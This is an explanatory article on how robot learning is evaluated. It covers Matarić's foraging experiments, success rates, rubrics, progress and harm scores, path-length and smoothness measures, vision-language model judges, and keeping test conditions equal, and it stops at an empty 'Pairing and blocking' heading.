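# Evaluating robots that learn: performance measures and the comparison of results

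## What is being evaluated when a robot learns

In robot learning, a robot acquires some of its behaviour from experience or examples, so engineers do not have to write every rule by hand. A robot arm may learn to fold towels from recordings of people folding them. A wheeled robot may learn by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward when they work. Evaluating such a robot means finding out how well it does its task after learning, and whether another learning method would have worked better.

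Learning methods are hard to compare on physical robots. Each attempt takes time, wears the hardware and starts from a slightly different state than the last, so researchers often compare methods on a few dozen attempts, or on the result of a single training run. How much such a small experiment can show depends on exactly what the researchers measured. Researchers also use words like "trial" for quite different things, which makes results harder to compare.

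A robot differs from, say, a program that learns a board game because it is *situated* and *embodied*, two terms from the robotics of the early 1990s. Situated means that it acts in an environment that keeps changing while it acts. Embodied means that it has a physical body, with limits and faults. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, based a new approach to artificial intelligence on these two properties and described how little change earlier robots had faced. Shakey, a mobile robot of the late 1960s, worked in mostly static surroundings. A "gremlin" might secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. For the Stanford Cart, only the angle of the sun changed, but even that made it fail because the moving shadows confused its estimate of its position.

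A robot is situated, so two attempts at a task are never quite the same test. Its results also depend on the particular machine as well as the program running on it, because it is embodied. Hexmoor and Meeden (1996), in their workshop review *Learning in autonomous robots*, noted that two robots of identical construction may perform quite differently because of slight differences in something like wheel radius.

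### Two definitions of learning

Hexmoor and Meeden opened their review with two definitions of learning. In Herbert Simon's 1983 definition, a system learns when it "makes changes to its internal structure so as to improve some metric" of its long-term performance, judged by a fixed standard. Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 definition is roughly "the improvement of a system's behaviour by making it more appropriate" for its environment. Hexmoor and Meeden read Simon as defining learning by a change in the system's internal representation, and Kaelbling as defining it by a change in behaviour that an outside observer can measure. They attribute Kaelbling's emphasis on the environment to the experience researchers had gained by then with physical robots.

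Simon's definition also requires an improvement in performance, so the contrast is easy to overstate. NUS's *CS 3243* (2004), a set of university lecture slides, quotes another wording attributed to Simon that does not mention internal structure. That wording refers to changes that help a system do "the task or tasks drawn from the same population" better the next time. Perhaps the more useful difference is the standard by which performance is judged. A robot that has learned its way around an office can do well by a fixed standard set last month but badly in the office today because somebody has moved the desks.

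The two definitions also call for different evidence. An evaluator can inspect what the robot's program has stored and compare it with a known right answer, or watch the robot and count what it gets done. Either method can mislead. A robot that has stored the right rule may still fail because its gripper slips, and another may succeed by a rule that no engineer would have written. Hoar, Wyatt and Hayes (1997), in *Multiple Evaluation Techniques for Robot Learning*, argued that evaluating a learning robot requires both internal and external measures, and ideally qualitative description alongside the numbers.

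### An experiment with foraging robots

*Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (Matarić, 1994), an MIT doctoral thesis, describes an early experiment that is small enough to analyze completely. A 1995 paper, *Evaluation of learning performance of situated embodied agents*, was based on the same work. A group of up to four robots had to learn to forage by finding pucks in an arena and carrying them to a home region. Each robot had a wheeled base, a gripper, bump and infrared sensors, and a radio for estimating its position and detecting other robots nearby. The arena was so small that the robots often got in one another's way.

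Matarić's robots had to learn only when to use each of four ready-made behaviours: safe-wandering (moving about without collisions), homing (heading for the home region), dispersion (moving away from other robots) and resting. Matarić also built in three reflexes, for grasping a puck, dropping it at home and avoiding obstacles. Four yes-or-no questions described the robot's situation: whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether it was night by an internal clock that divided time into longer "days" and shorter "nights". The answers gave 2⁴ = 16 possible conditions. With four behaviours to choose from in each, the robot had to fill in a table of 64 numbers.

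Such a narrow learning task fit the views of the time. Many presenters at the workshop that Hexmoor and Meeden reviewed argued that learning should take over only where the designer's knowledge runs out, because learning from scratch was too inefficient for any reasonably complex problem. Because the task was so narrow, any score from the experiment covers only sixteen choices, made on top of a good deal of engineering.

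The table, together with the instruction to pick the behaviour with the highest number in the current condition, is a *policy*, the rule by which a robot turns what it senses into actions. In present-day robots the policy is usually a trained neural network, which contains far more numbers but serves the same purpose. All 64 entries started at 50, so at first no behaviour ranked above another. Whenever its condition changed, the robot raised or lowered the number for the behaviour it had just been using and switched to another. It chose one it had not yet tried in the new condition or, if it had tried them all, the one with the highest number.

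A *learning method* is the procedure that produces a policy from experience, demonstrations (recordings of a person carrying out the task) or both. In this experiment, it consisted of a scheme for giving reward and a calculation that turned reward into table entries. Matarić compared three methods, which can be called single-goal, multiple-goal and progress.

The single-goal method rewarded a robot only for dropping a puck at home. It updated the table by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of taking an action a in a state s. When the action brings an immediate reward r and leads to a new state s′, the algorithm corrects its estimate as follows:

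Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction, and γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. Because each estimate depends partly on the estimate for the next state, the value of a delivery can spread backwards, over many repetitions, to the steps that led to it.

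The multiple-goal method changed both the reward and the arithmetic. A robot now gained for grasping a puck, for dropping one at home and for being at home when it "woke up" in the morning, and it lost for dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else. The entry for behaviour b in condition c was simply the running total of the reward it had earned:

A(c, b) = Σ R(c, t), summed over time t

The progress method kept this sum and these five events, and added what Matarić called progress estimators. When another robot was near, one estimator rewarded any increase in the distance between the two robots. When the robot was carrying a puck, the other rewarded movement towards home and penalised movement away from it.

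A *training run* is one complete execution of a learning method, ending in one policy. In Matarić's experiment, each run lasted fifteen minutes, and each of the three methods had twenty runs. Matarić called these runs "trials", and used the same word for a single try of a behaviour within a run. In robotics, a *trial* (or rollout) now usually means one attempt at a task by a policy, from a set starting state to success, failure or time-out. The "twenty trials" in the thesis are therefore twenty training runs. Matarić took the scores directly from the robots' tables and ran no separate trials of the finished policies.

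Repeated runs of the same method do not produce identical policies. One reason is that most learning programs use random numbers, for instance to set the starting values of a neural network. A *seed* is the number that fixes those random choices, and researchers commonly run a method with several different seeds to see how much the results vary. Matarić's robots made almost no random choices that a seed could fix, because their tables all started out the same and Matarić had found no need to add randomness to the choice of behaviour. Their runs varied because of where the robots started in the arena, what their sensors misread and when another robot got in the way. Using the same seed again therefore does not reproduce a run on physical robots.

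A *learning curve* plots performance against the amount of experience, time or data used in learning. Matarić recorded the tables twice a minute, which gives about thirty points per run. She chose the fifteen-minute limit because most runs reached a steady state after about ten minutes. The main comparison uses only the end of the curve.

### How the robots were scored

Matarić scored each run by the share of a best policy that the robot had learned by the end of fifteen minutes. She had derived this policy by hand from earlier foraging experiments and tested it separately against alternatives. Under the policy, a robot that has a puck and is away from home should head home, while an empty-handed robot that meets another one at home by day should disperse.

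| Method | Reward | Arithmetic | Share of the key learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-goal | Delivery of a puck | Q-learning | At most one third |
| Multiple-goal | Five events | Running sum | At least half; about 60% on average |
| Progress | Five events and two progress estimators | Running sum | At least two thirds |

Matarić rejected a more familiar measure, the absolute time each method took to converge on a policy that no longer changed, for two reasons. First, how long a robot needs to find the right policy depends on how often outside events put it into each condition. For example, night rarely fell while a robot was carrying a puck and avoiding another robot, so the robots seldom had the chance to try all four behaviours in that condition, however well they learned. Second, noise and error kept some parts of the table fluctuating, so waiting for a definite point of convergence was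 not feasible. Matarić therefore defined convergence by the relative order of the behaviours in each condition and ignored the exact numbers.

The objection is a good one, but it still partly applies to a score taken at fifteen minutes, because that score depends on how often events occurred in this arena as well as on the learning method. In a busier arena, or with a longer time limit, the rare conditions would have come up more often and the scores would probably have risen, even with the same method.

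Matarić also considered a single percentage too coarse, and examined every condition–behaviour pair by three criteria. The *number of trials* counted the tries within a run needed to reach a stable solution, whether right or wrong. *Correctness* identified solutions that were stable but wrong, and *stability* identified pairs whose order kept changing. These criteria can distinguish between two robots that both score 75%, where one has settled on a wrong behaviour in four conditions and the other is still switching between behaviours in four. More practice could well help the second robot but may do nothing for the first.

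Conditions that involved carrying a puck converged quickly and tended to remain stable, even though radio delays often gave the robots the wrong position. Conditions for finding pucks took longer because no progress estimator applied, and a robot could wander correctly for a long time before it reached a puck and received any reward. Two conditions kept oscillating because the alternatives were equally good. An empty-handed robot that meets another benefits from any movement away from it, so homing or wandering often works as well as dispersing.

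This last observation weakens the headline score, which allows only one right answer per condition. Matarić printed the final table of one robot trained by the progress method, and its top choices agree with the key in 15 of the 16 conditions. The exception is the condition in which the robot is carrying a puck by day, away from home, with another robot near. The key gives homing, while the learned table has safe-wandering at 100 and homing at 95. This near tie lowers the score as much as choosing resting would have. The score also gives conditions that hardly ever occur the same weight as frequent ones.

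A robot that picked one of the four behaviours at random in every condition would match the key in four conditions out of sixteen on average, or 25%, so "at most one third" is not far above chance. The single-goal robots were not guessing, however, because they learned the same few pairs in every run, the ones for which reward was immediate and reliable.

The score is an internal measure of what the robot has stored, and does not count the pucks it collects. Matarić's *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), a two-page account of the same work, also mentions an external check, a comparison of the learning robots with hard-wired foraging, but gives no figures for it.

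### What the comparison supports

The cleanest comparison is between the multiple-goal and progress methods, which use the same arithmetic and the same five events and differ only in their reward functions. Matarić also reported that the robots could not learn the complete policy when either of the two progress estimators was missing, which is further evidence that the estimators produced the improvement. Besides providing reward, though, the estimators cut short any behaviour that was making no progress, so that the robot tried something else, and Matarić credited part of the gain to this extra exploration. The experiment therefore supports adding the estimators as a package, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the reward and how much from the cut-off.

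The single-goal and multiple-goal methods differed in both reward and algorithm. Matarić attributed Q-learning's poor performance to delayed reward, reasoning that what happened to a robot depended so much on the others that its sequence of behaviours had no regular order for the algorithm to exploit. That may well be right, but showing it would require two more sets of runs, one using Q-learning with all five events and the other using the running sum with deliveries alone.

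In the later paper *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch used Q-learning throughout and varied only the reward. Simulated teams of one to eight robots sorted coloured objects into two bins. One of the rewards followed Matarić's idea of rewarding intermediate steps, such as picking up an object or moving towards a bin. Teams trained with it settled on a policy fastest, but with enough training, teams whose robots were rewarded only for their own deliveries collected practically the same number of objects.

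If the same was true in the MIT arena, the single-goal robots were perhaps only slow to learn, and fifteen minutes was too short for the learning to show. The levelling-off at ten minutes is some evidence against this, but a curve can stay flat for a long time when reward is rare. Balch's experiment also differed from Matarić's. It used a different task, trained the robots in simulation, penalised them at every step before a delivery, and had no reward term for interference because every behaviour already included avoidance of other robots.

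The error bars in Matarić's chart mark the best and worst of the twenty runs. Readers who expect error bars to show the uncertainty of an average will misread them. The range from best to worst depends on only two runs and tends to widen as runs are added, whereas the uncertainty of the average shrinks.

Matarić also discarded runs in which a sensor failed persistently. This is reasonable when the question is about learning on working robots, and it does not bias the comparison if failures affect all methods equally. But if one method led to more collisions, and collisions broke sensors, discarding those runs would make that method look better than it was. The thesis does not report how many runs were discarded, so readers cannot check for this bias.

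The shared arena is the most awkward of the three. When Matarić tried the methods on groups of three and four robots, all of them suffered from interference, and each took longer to converge as more robots learned at once. The single-goal method declined fastest as the groups grew, so the gap between it and the others depends partly on group size. The exception was dispersion, which the robots learned faster and more accurately in larger groups. Robots that learn side by side also compete for the same pucks, and one that learns early leaves fewer for the others to practise with, so their scores are not independent. If the twenty scores for a method came from groups of four, they could represent as few as five separate sessions, and Matarić does not say how the runs were divided.

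The order of the three methods is probably still right. Matching two thirds of the key is much better than matching one third, and the weaker methods missed the parts of the policy for which the progress estimators supplied reward. It is much less certain how large the advantage is or whether it would hold in another arena.

### Testing a policy and testing a method

The printed table that matched the key in 15 conditions and the average over twenty runs give different information. The table is one finished policy. To learn how well it forages, one would stop the learning, put the table on a robot and run many trials from set starting states. The result would describe only that table, not what another fifteen minutes of training with the same method would produce. The only way to find that out is to train again several times and test each resulting policy.

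Balch did something similar with physical robots. A robot started with a random policy and went through one timed trial. Balch then trained its table in the simulator and put it back on the robot for one more trial. This was repeated five times with one robot and five times with a team of two, and the robots did much better after training. Five training runs per team size give some evidence about the method, though not much. The single trial after each run gives very little evidence about that run's policy, because bad luck can make a good policy look like a poor one.

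The opposite design, with one policy and a hundred trials, gives a fairly precise success rate for that policy. Someone choosing a robot for a warehouse needs that number, since the robot will use the same policy there. For a researcher comparing learning methods, however, the hundred trials are a sample of only one training run, and more trials of the same policy can't show whether that run was lucky.

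## Scoring one attempt at a task

The simplest way to score a trial is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average of these scores is the success rate, the most common measure in robot learning. The evaluator records only whether each trial met the success criterion, so the measure's reliability depends heavily on how clear that criterion is.

### Success or failure

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, then moved the cup around above the table for a few seconds, put it down and tipped it over. Of the three authors watching, two considered the trial a failure and one considered it a success. In a set of twenty trials, one such disagreement changes the success rate by five percentage points.

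A more exact criterion would have settled the matter: the robot picks up the cup, pours all the ice cubes into the sink and puts the cup back on the table without tipping it over. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the behaviour's designer write the criterion in advance and somebody else apply it, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the wording.

The criterion must also specify when success is judged. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) compares its scores with the verdicts of human evaluators in RoboArena, a project that tests policies on physical robots at several universities. A RoboArena evaluator could count lifting an object as success even if the robot then dropped it, whereas RoboGrade scores the state at the end of the attempt.

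Even a well-chosen success criterion leaves out much of what happens during an attempt. RoboGrade contains about 2,300 recorded attempts from 23 sources. Of the successful attempts, 38.9% involved a harmful event (such as a collision), a repeated attempt at some step, or both. Of the failed attempts, 61.2% completed part of the task.

### Rubrics of subgoals

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no questions that the evaluator answers for each trial. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used one for a task in which two robot arms each pick up a spatula, the right arm flips a pancake, and the left arm lifts it onto a plate. The table gives the number of "yes" answers for three policies.

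| Question | Policy A (18 trials) | Policy B (17 trials) | Policy C (23 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right arm picked up spatula? | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| Left arm picked up spatula? | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| Robot flipped pancake? | 18 | 16 | 23 |
| Robot picked up pancake? | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Overall success? | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Robot collided with anything? | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Policy C flipped the pancake in every trial but succeeded in only 4 of 23, or 17%. Eighteen of its 19 failures came at one step, lifting the pancake, so its developers know where to look for the fault. The success rate alone makes the policy look nearly worthless and doesn't show where it fails. The rubric adds little work, because an evaluator has to stand by the robot anyway. But a clean grasp of the spatula and a clumsy one both get a "yes", and the rubric misses any fault that its author did not think to ask about.

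A written description of the failures can fill some of these gaps. In another comparison by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two policies had to place an energy bar on a wooden tray. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and policy B in 14 of 20, a difference too small to justify preferring either. In six of its seven failures, policy A failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. Policy B picked up the bar in all 20 trials, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Policy A therefore needs to get better at grasping the bar, and policy B at locating the tray.

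Hoar and colleagues favoured this mixture of counts and description. They applied four techniques to a robot that learned to push boxes, drawing on fields that included psychology and the study of animal behaviour. Measuring what a robot has stored is harder with present-day policies. Matarić could check a table of 64 numbers against an answer key, but nobody has such a key for the contents of a large neural network.

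### Progress scores and their weights

A progress score turns the rubric into one number by giving credit for each completed part. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a test of policies on physical robots, divides each task into stages worth ten points in all and deducts half a point for every retry. A robot can therefore get a low score for completing the task after many retries, or a high score despite failing at the last step. In *FLORA* (2026), a set of models for processing robot data, each step of a rubric has two to five labelled score levels, and the steps' maximum scores add up to one. Graders must pick one of these levels, so they can't invent a score for an awkward case.

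The RoboGrade score also covers harm. It runs from 0 to 5, and its formula is

s = B − H − R − u

B is 5 for a completed task and otherwise four times the share of milestones reached. H is the penalty for the worst harm, 0.5 if minor and 2 if severe. R is 0.5 for one or two retries and 1 for three or more. The last term, u, is 1 if a failed attempt leaves the robot unable to finish without help. Any attempt that makes some progress scores at least 1.

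A robot that fits a cylinder after one drop and one retry gets 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4. One that completes its task but causes severe harm and needs three retries gets 2, less than the 3 points for a clean failure that reached three of four milestones and left the task possible to finish. Whether the failure was the better attempt depends on what the robot broke and what the task was for.

Critics object that such weights are arbitrary. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), which proposes a learned measure of progress instead, points out that every task needs its own stages, thresholds and weights, and that human judgements of them may vary. One reply is that researchers can fix the weights before the first trial, so that nobody can choose weights that favour their own method after seeing the results. This removes a source of bias, but the weights can still be bad.

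A score can also be checked against people's preferences. Navasardyan and colleagues adjusted their weights using human feedback and then had two annotators compare 200 pairs of attempts. The score matched the annotators' preferences on 80% of pairs on average, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88%. It did worse on pairs of successes that RoboArena evaluators had judged equal, reproducing only 35% of these ties, against 83% for a score based on progress alone. Those evaluators apparently gave less weight to retries and minor harm than the formula does.

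The other check is to vary the weights and see whether the ranking changes. In the pancake task, policy C beats policy B only at flipping, by 23 out of 23 to 16 out of 17. C would overtake B only if flipping counted about eight times as much as lifting and serving the pancake combined. B stays ahead of C under any sensible weights on these steps, so the objection has little force in this case. If a modest change of weights reverses the order of two policies, the subgoal counts are more informative than the total.

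### Time and path length

Completion time needs a clearly defined start and end. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) stops the clock on a cup-stacking task when the gripper has completed 90% of the movement that releases the second cup. It reports the mean time over successful trials only, which leaves out the time lost in failures, so a policy that succeeds only from easy starting positions can look fast.

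The same paper reports successes per minute. Suppose one policy succeeds in nine of ten trials, taking 8 seconds each time, and another succeeds in five of ten, taking 5 seconds each time. Failed trials run to a 10-second limit. The second policy has the shorter completion time, but it achieves 4.0 successes per minute of running time, compared with 6.6 for the first.

For robots that travel to a goal, researchers usually measure distance. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed *success weighted by path length*, or SPL. For N trials it is

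SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Sᵢ is 1 if trial i succeeded and 0 if not, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. The evaluator therefore needs a map as well as a record of the robot's position. A robot that succeeds but takes a path twice as long as the shortest one scores 0.5 for that trial. Taking the maximum in the denominator keeps the score from exceeding 1.

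Anderson and colleagues also required the robot to signal that it had finished, so that it could not succeed by just passing the goal. By default, the robot had to be within twice its body width of the goal when it signalled. Some researchers also report "oracle success", which counts a trial as successful if the robot came close enough at any moment. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), a large gap between oracle success and ordinary success indicates that a robot has trouble learning when to stop.

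SPL combines success rate and path efficiency, which a buyer might want to see separately. A robot that reaches half its goals by the shortest path scores 0.5, and so does one that reaches all of them by paths twice as long. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists other faults, including that turning in place does not lower the score and that scores are not comparable between short and long routes. A one-metre detour lowers the score to 0.67 on a two-metre route but only to 0.95 on a twenty-metre one. The shortest path may also be slow, because it tends to turn tightly around obstacles, so *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) replaces distance with time.

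### Smoothness

Two successful trials can look very different to a person standing beside the robot. The usual measure of smoothness, *spectral arc length* or SPARC, comes from research on human movement, including recovery after a stroke. Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015), in *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, define smoothness as the absence of interruptions, whatever the size or duration of the movement. The calculation starts from a record of speed over time and splits it into components of different frequencies ω. Dividing the strength of each component by the strength at zero frequency gives a curve V̂(ω), whose length, with a minus sign, is the score:

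SPARC = −∫ √[ (1/ω_c)² + (dV̂/dω)² ] dω, from 0 to ω_c

The cut-off ω_c is the frequency above which the curve stays below a small threshold, but it is capped at a fixed maximum. Stopping and starting again adds bumps to the curve, which make it longer and the score more negative. Older measures based on jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, are more sensitive to noise in the recording.

In trials of one policy that pushed a bowl across a table, Kress-Gazit and colleagues found smoothness values from −2.72 to −11.13 for the arm's movement before it touched the bowl. The trials with the two extreme values both succeeded, but the smoother one took 4 seconds. The other took 15 seconds, and the arm moved back and forth above the bowl before touching it.

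SPARC values are easy to misuse when comparing experiments. Balasubramanian and colleagues warn against comparing the smoothness of completely different tasks, since some tasks require stops. *DAM-VLA* (2026) left one policy out of its comparison because that policy issued 25 commands a second and the others issued 100. Converting its commands to the higher rate would have produced small steps and a worse score, however well the arm moved. Some papers also omit the minus sign from SPARC, so their lower values mean smoother motion.

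### Collisions and rules about safety

A robot may complete a task quickly and smoothly but still knock over a glass. The simplest safety measure is the number of collisions, but it counts a light touch the same as a broken plate, so RoboGrade also grades severity. Measures of the robot's motion miss some damage. *Shades of Success* (2026) describes successful trials in which the robot disturbed the relation between objects without slowing down or moving differently. Path length, jerk and a learned progress score did not detect the fault.

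*Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for stating rules about measured signals over time. A program can check such a rule against the recording of a trial and calculate by how much the robot kept or broke it, a number called the robustness. In the bowl-pushing task, Kress-Gazit and colleagues preferred that the arm not touch the table while it pushed. They used two signals. One was the height z of the end of the arm above the table, and the other was the reading of a contact sensor, about 20 when the arm touched nothing and over 500 when it touched something. Their rule was

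□((contact > 100) → (z > 0.25))

The square means "at every moment of the trial" and the arrow means "if … then", so whenever the arm is touching something, its height must be greater than 0.25.

The calculation works from the inside outwards. At any moment, the margin for "z > 0.25" is z − 0.25, which is positive if the statement is true and negative if it is false. An if–then rule holds when its "if" part is false or its "then" part is true. The "if" part is false by a margin of 100 − contact, and the rule takes the larger of the two margins. Since the rule has to hold throughout, the trial as a whole gets the worst value of any moment t:

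robustness = min over t of max(100 − contact(t), z(t) − 0.25)

If the arm never touches anything, the contact reading stays near 20 and the first margin near 80. The height margin is far smaller, so the trial scores about 80. Once the arm touches the bowl, the first margin drops below −400 and the height margin sets the score. A lowest height of 0.27 during contact scores 0.02, while 0.24 scores −0.01, which breaks the rule. The results for six policies therefore cluster around 80 and around 0.

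The trials that scored near 80 are the ones in which the robot missed the bowl. They satisfy the rule because it concerns only what happens during contact, and their scores are high only because of the sensor's units. Robustness is therefore useful for comparing trials within a cluster, but it should be paired with a measure of success. Analyzing the trials this way showed two different weaknesses. One policy missed the bowl most often, in nine trials, and another most often pushed with the arm too low.

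### People, sensors and models as judges

A human evaluator can apply almost any criterion, but not always in the same way as the next person. Bryson, Lowe and Stein, in *Hypothesis Testing for Complex Agents*, recommended using several raters and checking their agreement with statistics such as kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

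In *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second annotator labeled 1,000 simulated household trials as success or failure and agreed with the first on 95.4%. About 58% of the trials in the full set were successes, so two people guessing "success" at that rate would agree on about 51%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.9.

Graders can also agree closely on finer scales. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts graded each attempt from 1 to 10, and the reliability of a single expert's grade was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But the experts knew whether each attempt had succeeded, which probably brought their grades closer together.

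Evaluators who know which policy is running may also favour one unintentionally. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), the scorers did not know which policy was running, and one person scored all the trials of a given task, so a strict scorer was equally strict with every policy. The scorers had written the rubric themselves, which probably makes scoring more consistent but means that no separate evaluator checks the rubric for unclear wording, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues wanted.

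Sensors and simulators apply a rule the same way every time, even when the rule is wrong. Lyu and colleagues examined the built-in success checks of RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. One check counted an attempt as a success when the mug was lying on its side under the coffee dispenser. Another passed a robot that turned the heat up when told to lower it, because the knob was still within the "low" range. Across 6,500 trials, the checks agreed with human labels on only 69%. They passed 22% of the failures and rejected 37% of the successes.

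Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to judge recordings of trials. The usual measure of such a judge is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%. Results from one source of data can overstate a judge's accuracy. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) cites a 2025 study that measured 89% for GPT-4o on data from a single project. On *FailBench*'s own collection of 2,197 attempts from fourteen sources, GPT-4o averaged 69%, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best of thirteen judges, averaged 77%. No judge exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a part is fully in place.

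Newer models do better on some data. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested a judge trained on robot videos alongside general-purpose models:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 arm (%) | Balanced accuracy, other laboratories and robots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9 | 73.9 |

RoboJev had trained on other recordings of the SO-101, a low-cost arm. The second set is probably just harder to judge, since the general-purpose models dropped about as much on it as RoboJev did, so RoboJev's drop need not mean that it failed to generalise from its training. The comparison between the models is uneven, because RoboJev received at least ten images per trial and the general-purpose models received four. In a third set, of 200 videos from the public, the human labeller could not tell success from failure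 in 65.

A judge's errors can distort a comparison even if they affect all policies equally. The judge in *OSCAR* (2026) recognised 66% of real successes and 90% of failures. If a policy's true success rate is p, the measured rate will be 0.66p + 0.10(1 − p), or 0.10 + 0.56p. A true difference of 20 percentage points between two policies would therefore be measured as about 11.

Errors that vary between policies are worse, because they can change the ranking. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the kitchen simulator's checks with their own judge, the success rate of the policy RLDX-1 fell from 70% to 40%, and it dropped from second place to last among four policies. Annotators reviewed every disagreement between the checks and the judge without knowing which verdict came from which, and they sided with the new judge in 95% of cases.

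That judge, PROVE, fixes its criteria for success before it sees the result. A model first writes conditions for success from the instruction alone. It then revises them using a picture of the starting scene, for instance to drop a demand that the robot close a door that was already open. It revises them again using a generated picture of the finished task, then checks whether images from the end of the trial meet the final conditions. Agreement with human labels was 82.5% when the conditions came from the instruction alone and 96.8% after both revisions. When the model could also look at the generated picture while checking, agreement fell to 90.4%, probably because the picture shows only one of several acceptable results. GPT-6.1 Sol, judging directly from the instruction and the final images, reached 86.1%.

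All these figures concern success. In the RoboGrade tests, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on task completion but correctly classified only 34.1% of the clips with severe harm. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced the reference labels, and people reviewed only about half of them, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even so, an automatic judge that is accurate enough to measure a success rate may miss most serious accidents.

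## Keeping test conditions equal

A comparison can be wrong even if every trial is scored correctly, because one policy may have had easier trials. The *initial conditions* of a trial are the state of the robot, objects, lighting and cameras when it starts. Only a simulator can reproduce them exactly. *RoboChallenge* found that the success rate of the same policy on the same task and objects could change from 0% to 100% between tests.

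### Two tests of shirt folding

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies that fold a T-shirt with two robot arms. They used five starting arrangements, numbered 0 to 4, and ran each policy five times from each one. Policy A succeeded in 18 of 25 trials (72%) and policy B in 20 of 25 (80%). Both succeeded every time on arrangements 0, 1 and 2. On arrangements 3 and 4, A succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and B in 5 of 10. An evaluator who tested A mainly on arrangements 1 and 2, and B mainly on 3 and 4, would have concluded that A was much better.

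After the laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran policy A eight more times, twice each on arrangements 0, 1, 3 and 4. It failed all eight trials. The four failures on arrangements 3 and 4 are not surprising, because A had succeeded in only three of ten earlier trials there. But it had succeeded in all ten earlier trials on arrangements 0 and 1, so its four failures on those suggest that something in the surroundings had changed. The researchers suspected a *distribution shift*, a difference in conditions between the two sessions, but did not identify its cause.

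### Sources of unwanted difference

Test conditions can also change without anyone altering the setup. *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) describes about 33,000 trials in which two robots at Google moved foam dice from one bin to another. The software and the policy stayed the same for more than five months. Bose and Kuang compared the success rate in earlier periods with that of the last two weeks. If conditions had stayed constant, most of the 95% confidence intervals for the difference should have included zero, but only one did. The differences disappeared when they sorted the same trials into groups at random, so that each group mixed early and late trials.

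If researchers test policy A one week and policy B the next, running more trials measures the difference between the two weeks more precisely but does not separate the effect of the policies from the effect of changed conditions. Bose and Kuang list bumps, wear, lighting and battery charge, which affects motor force, among the possible causes of a difference between weeks. Cameras also drift out of position over time.

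The person who resets the scene can also affect the results. RoboChallenge compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. Experienced testers, who had recorded the training demonstrations, tried to reproduce the arrangements in them. Newcomers, who had read only the task instructions, got less stable results. The policies' own developers got the highest success rates. They noticed where the robot tended to succeed and put the objects there again in later trials, which RoboChallenge calls the "sweet-spot effect". The developers were trying to raise the success rate, so the experiment shows how much placement can distort a result, but not how much it usually does.

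### Matching the starting arrangements

An *image overlay* leaves the tester much less choice about where to place the objects. Researchers first save a camera picture of each starting arrangement. Before a trial, the tester sees this picture as a transparent layer over the live camera view and moves the objects until the two match. RoboChallenge uses pictures from demonstrations kept out of the training data. Its results were more stable with overlays than with experienced testers working unaided.

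Printed stencils are an older solution. In *The ACRV Picking Benchmark (APB)* (2016), a test of robots that pick items from shelves, the tester lays a stencil in the shelf bin and places the object on its markers. The object should cover the markers completely so that they do not affect the robot's vision.

An overlay is accurate only if its camera is in the correct position, so the test station in *RoboDojo* (2026) uses custom parts to hold the table, arms and cameras in fixed positions relative to one another.

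Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend that policies be evaluated by people who did not record the demonstrations, because those who did know how to set up the scene so that the policy succeeds. The same person or group should then run all the trials. Following this advice may mean using newcomers as evaluators. Newcomers' results were unstable in RoboChallenge, but an overlay supplies most of the knowledge they lack.

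### Order and blinding

Even when the objects are matched, the battery runs down and the sunlight changes during testing, so evaluators *interleave* the trials, running all the policies in turn within one session instead of finishing one policy before starting the next. They should also randomise the order within each round, because if policy A always goes first, policy B always gets a lower battery and a shirt that A has just creased.

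In a *blind* test, a program randomly orders the policies and hides the order from the evaluator, who cannot favour one when setting up the scene or deciding when to end a trial. The evaluator may still learn to recognise the policies, because they often move differently. In the energy-bar comparison by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy moved more smoothly and never missed its grasp, so an attentive evaluator could probably have told the two apart after a few trials.

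RoboChallenge proposes that in future competitions the tester prepare the scene before the system chooses a policy at random, so that a guess about the policy cannot influence the setup. However, a separate draw for each trial gives the policies different starting arrangements.

### Pairing and blocking

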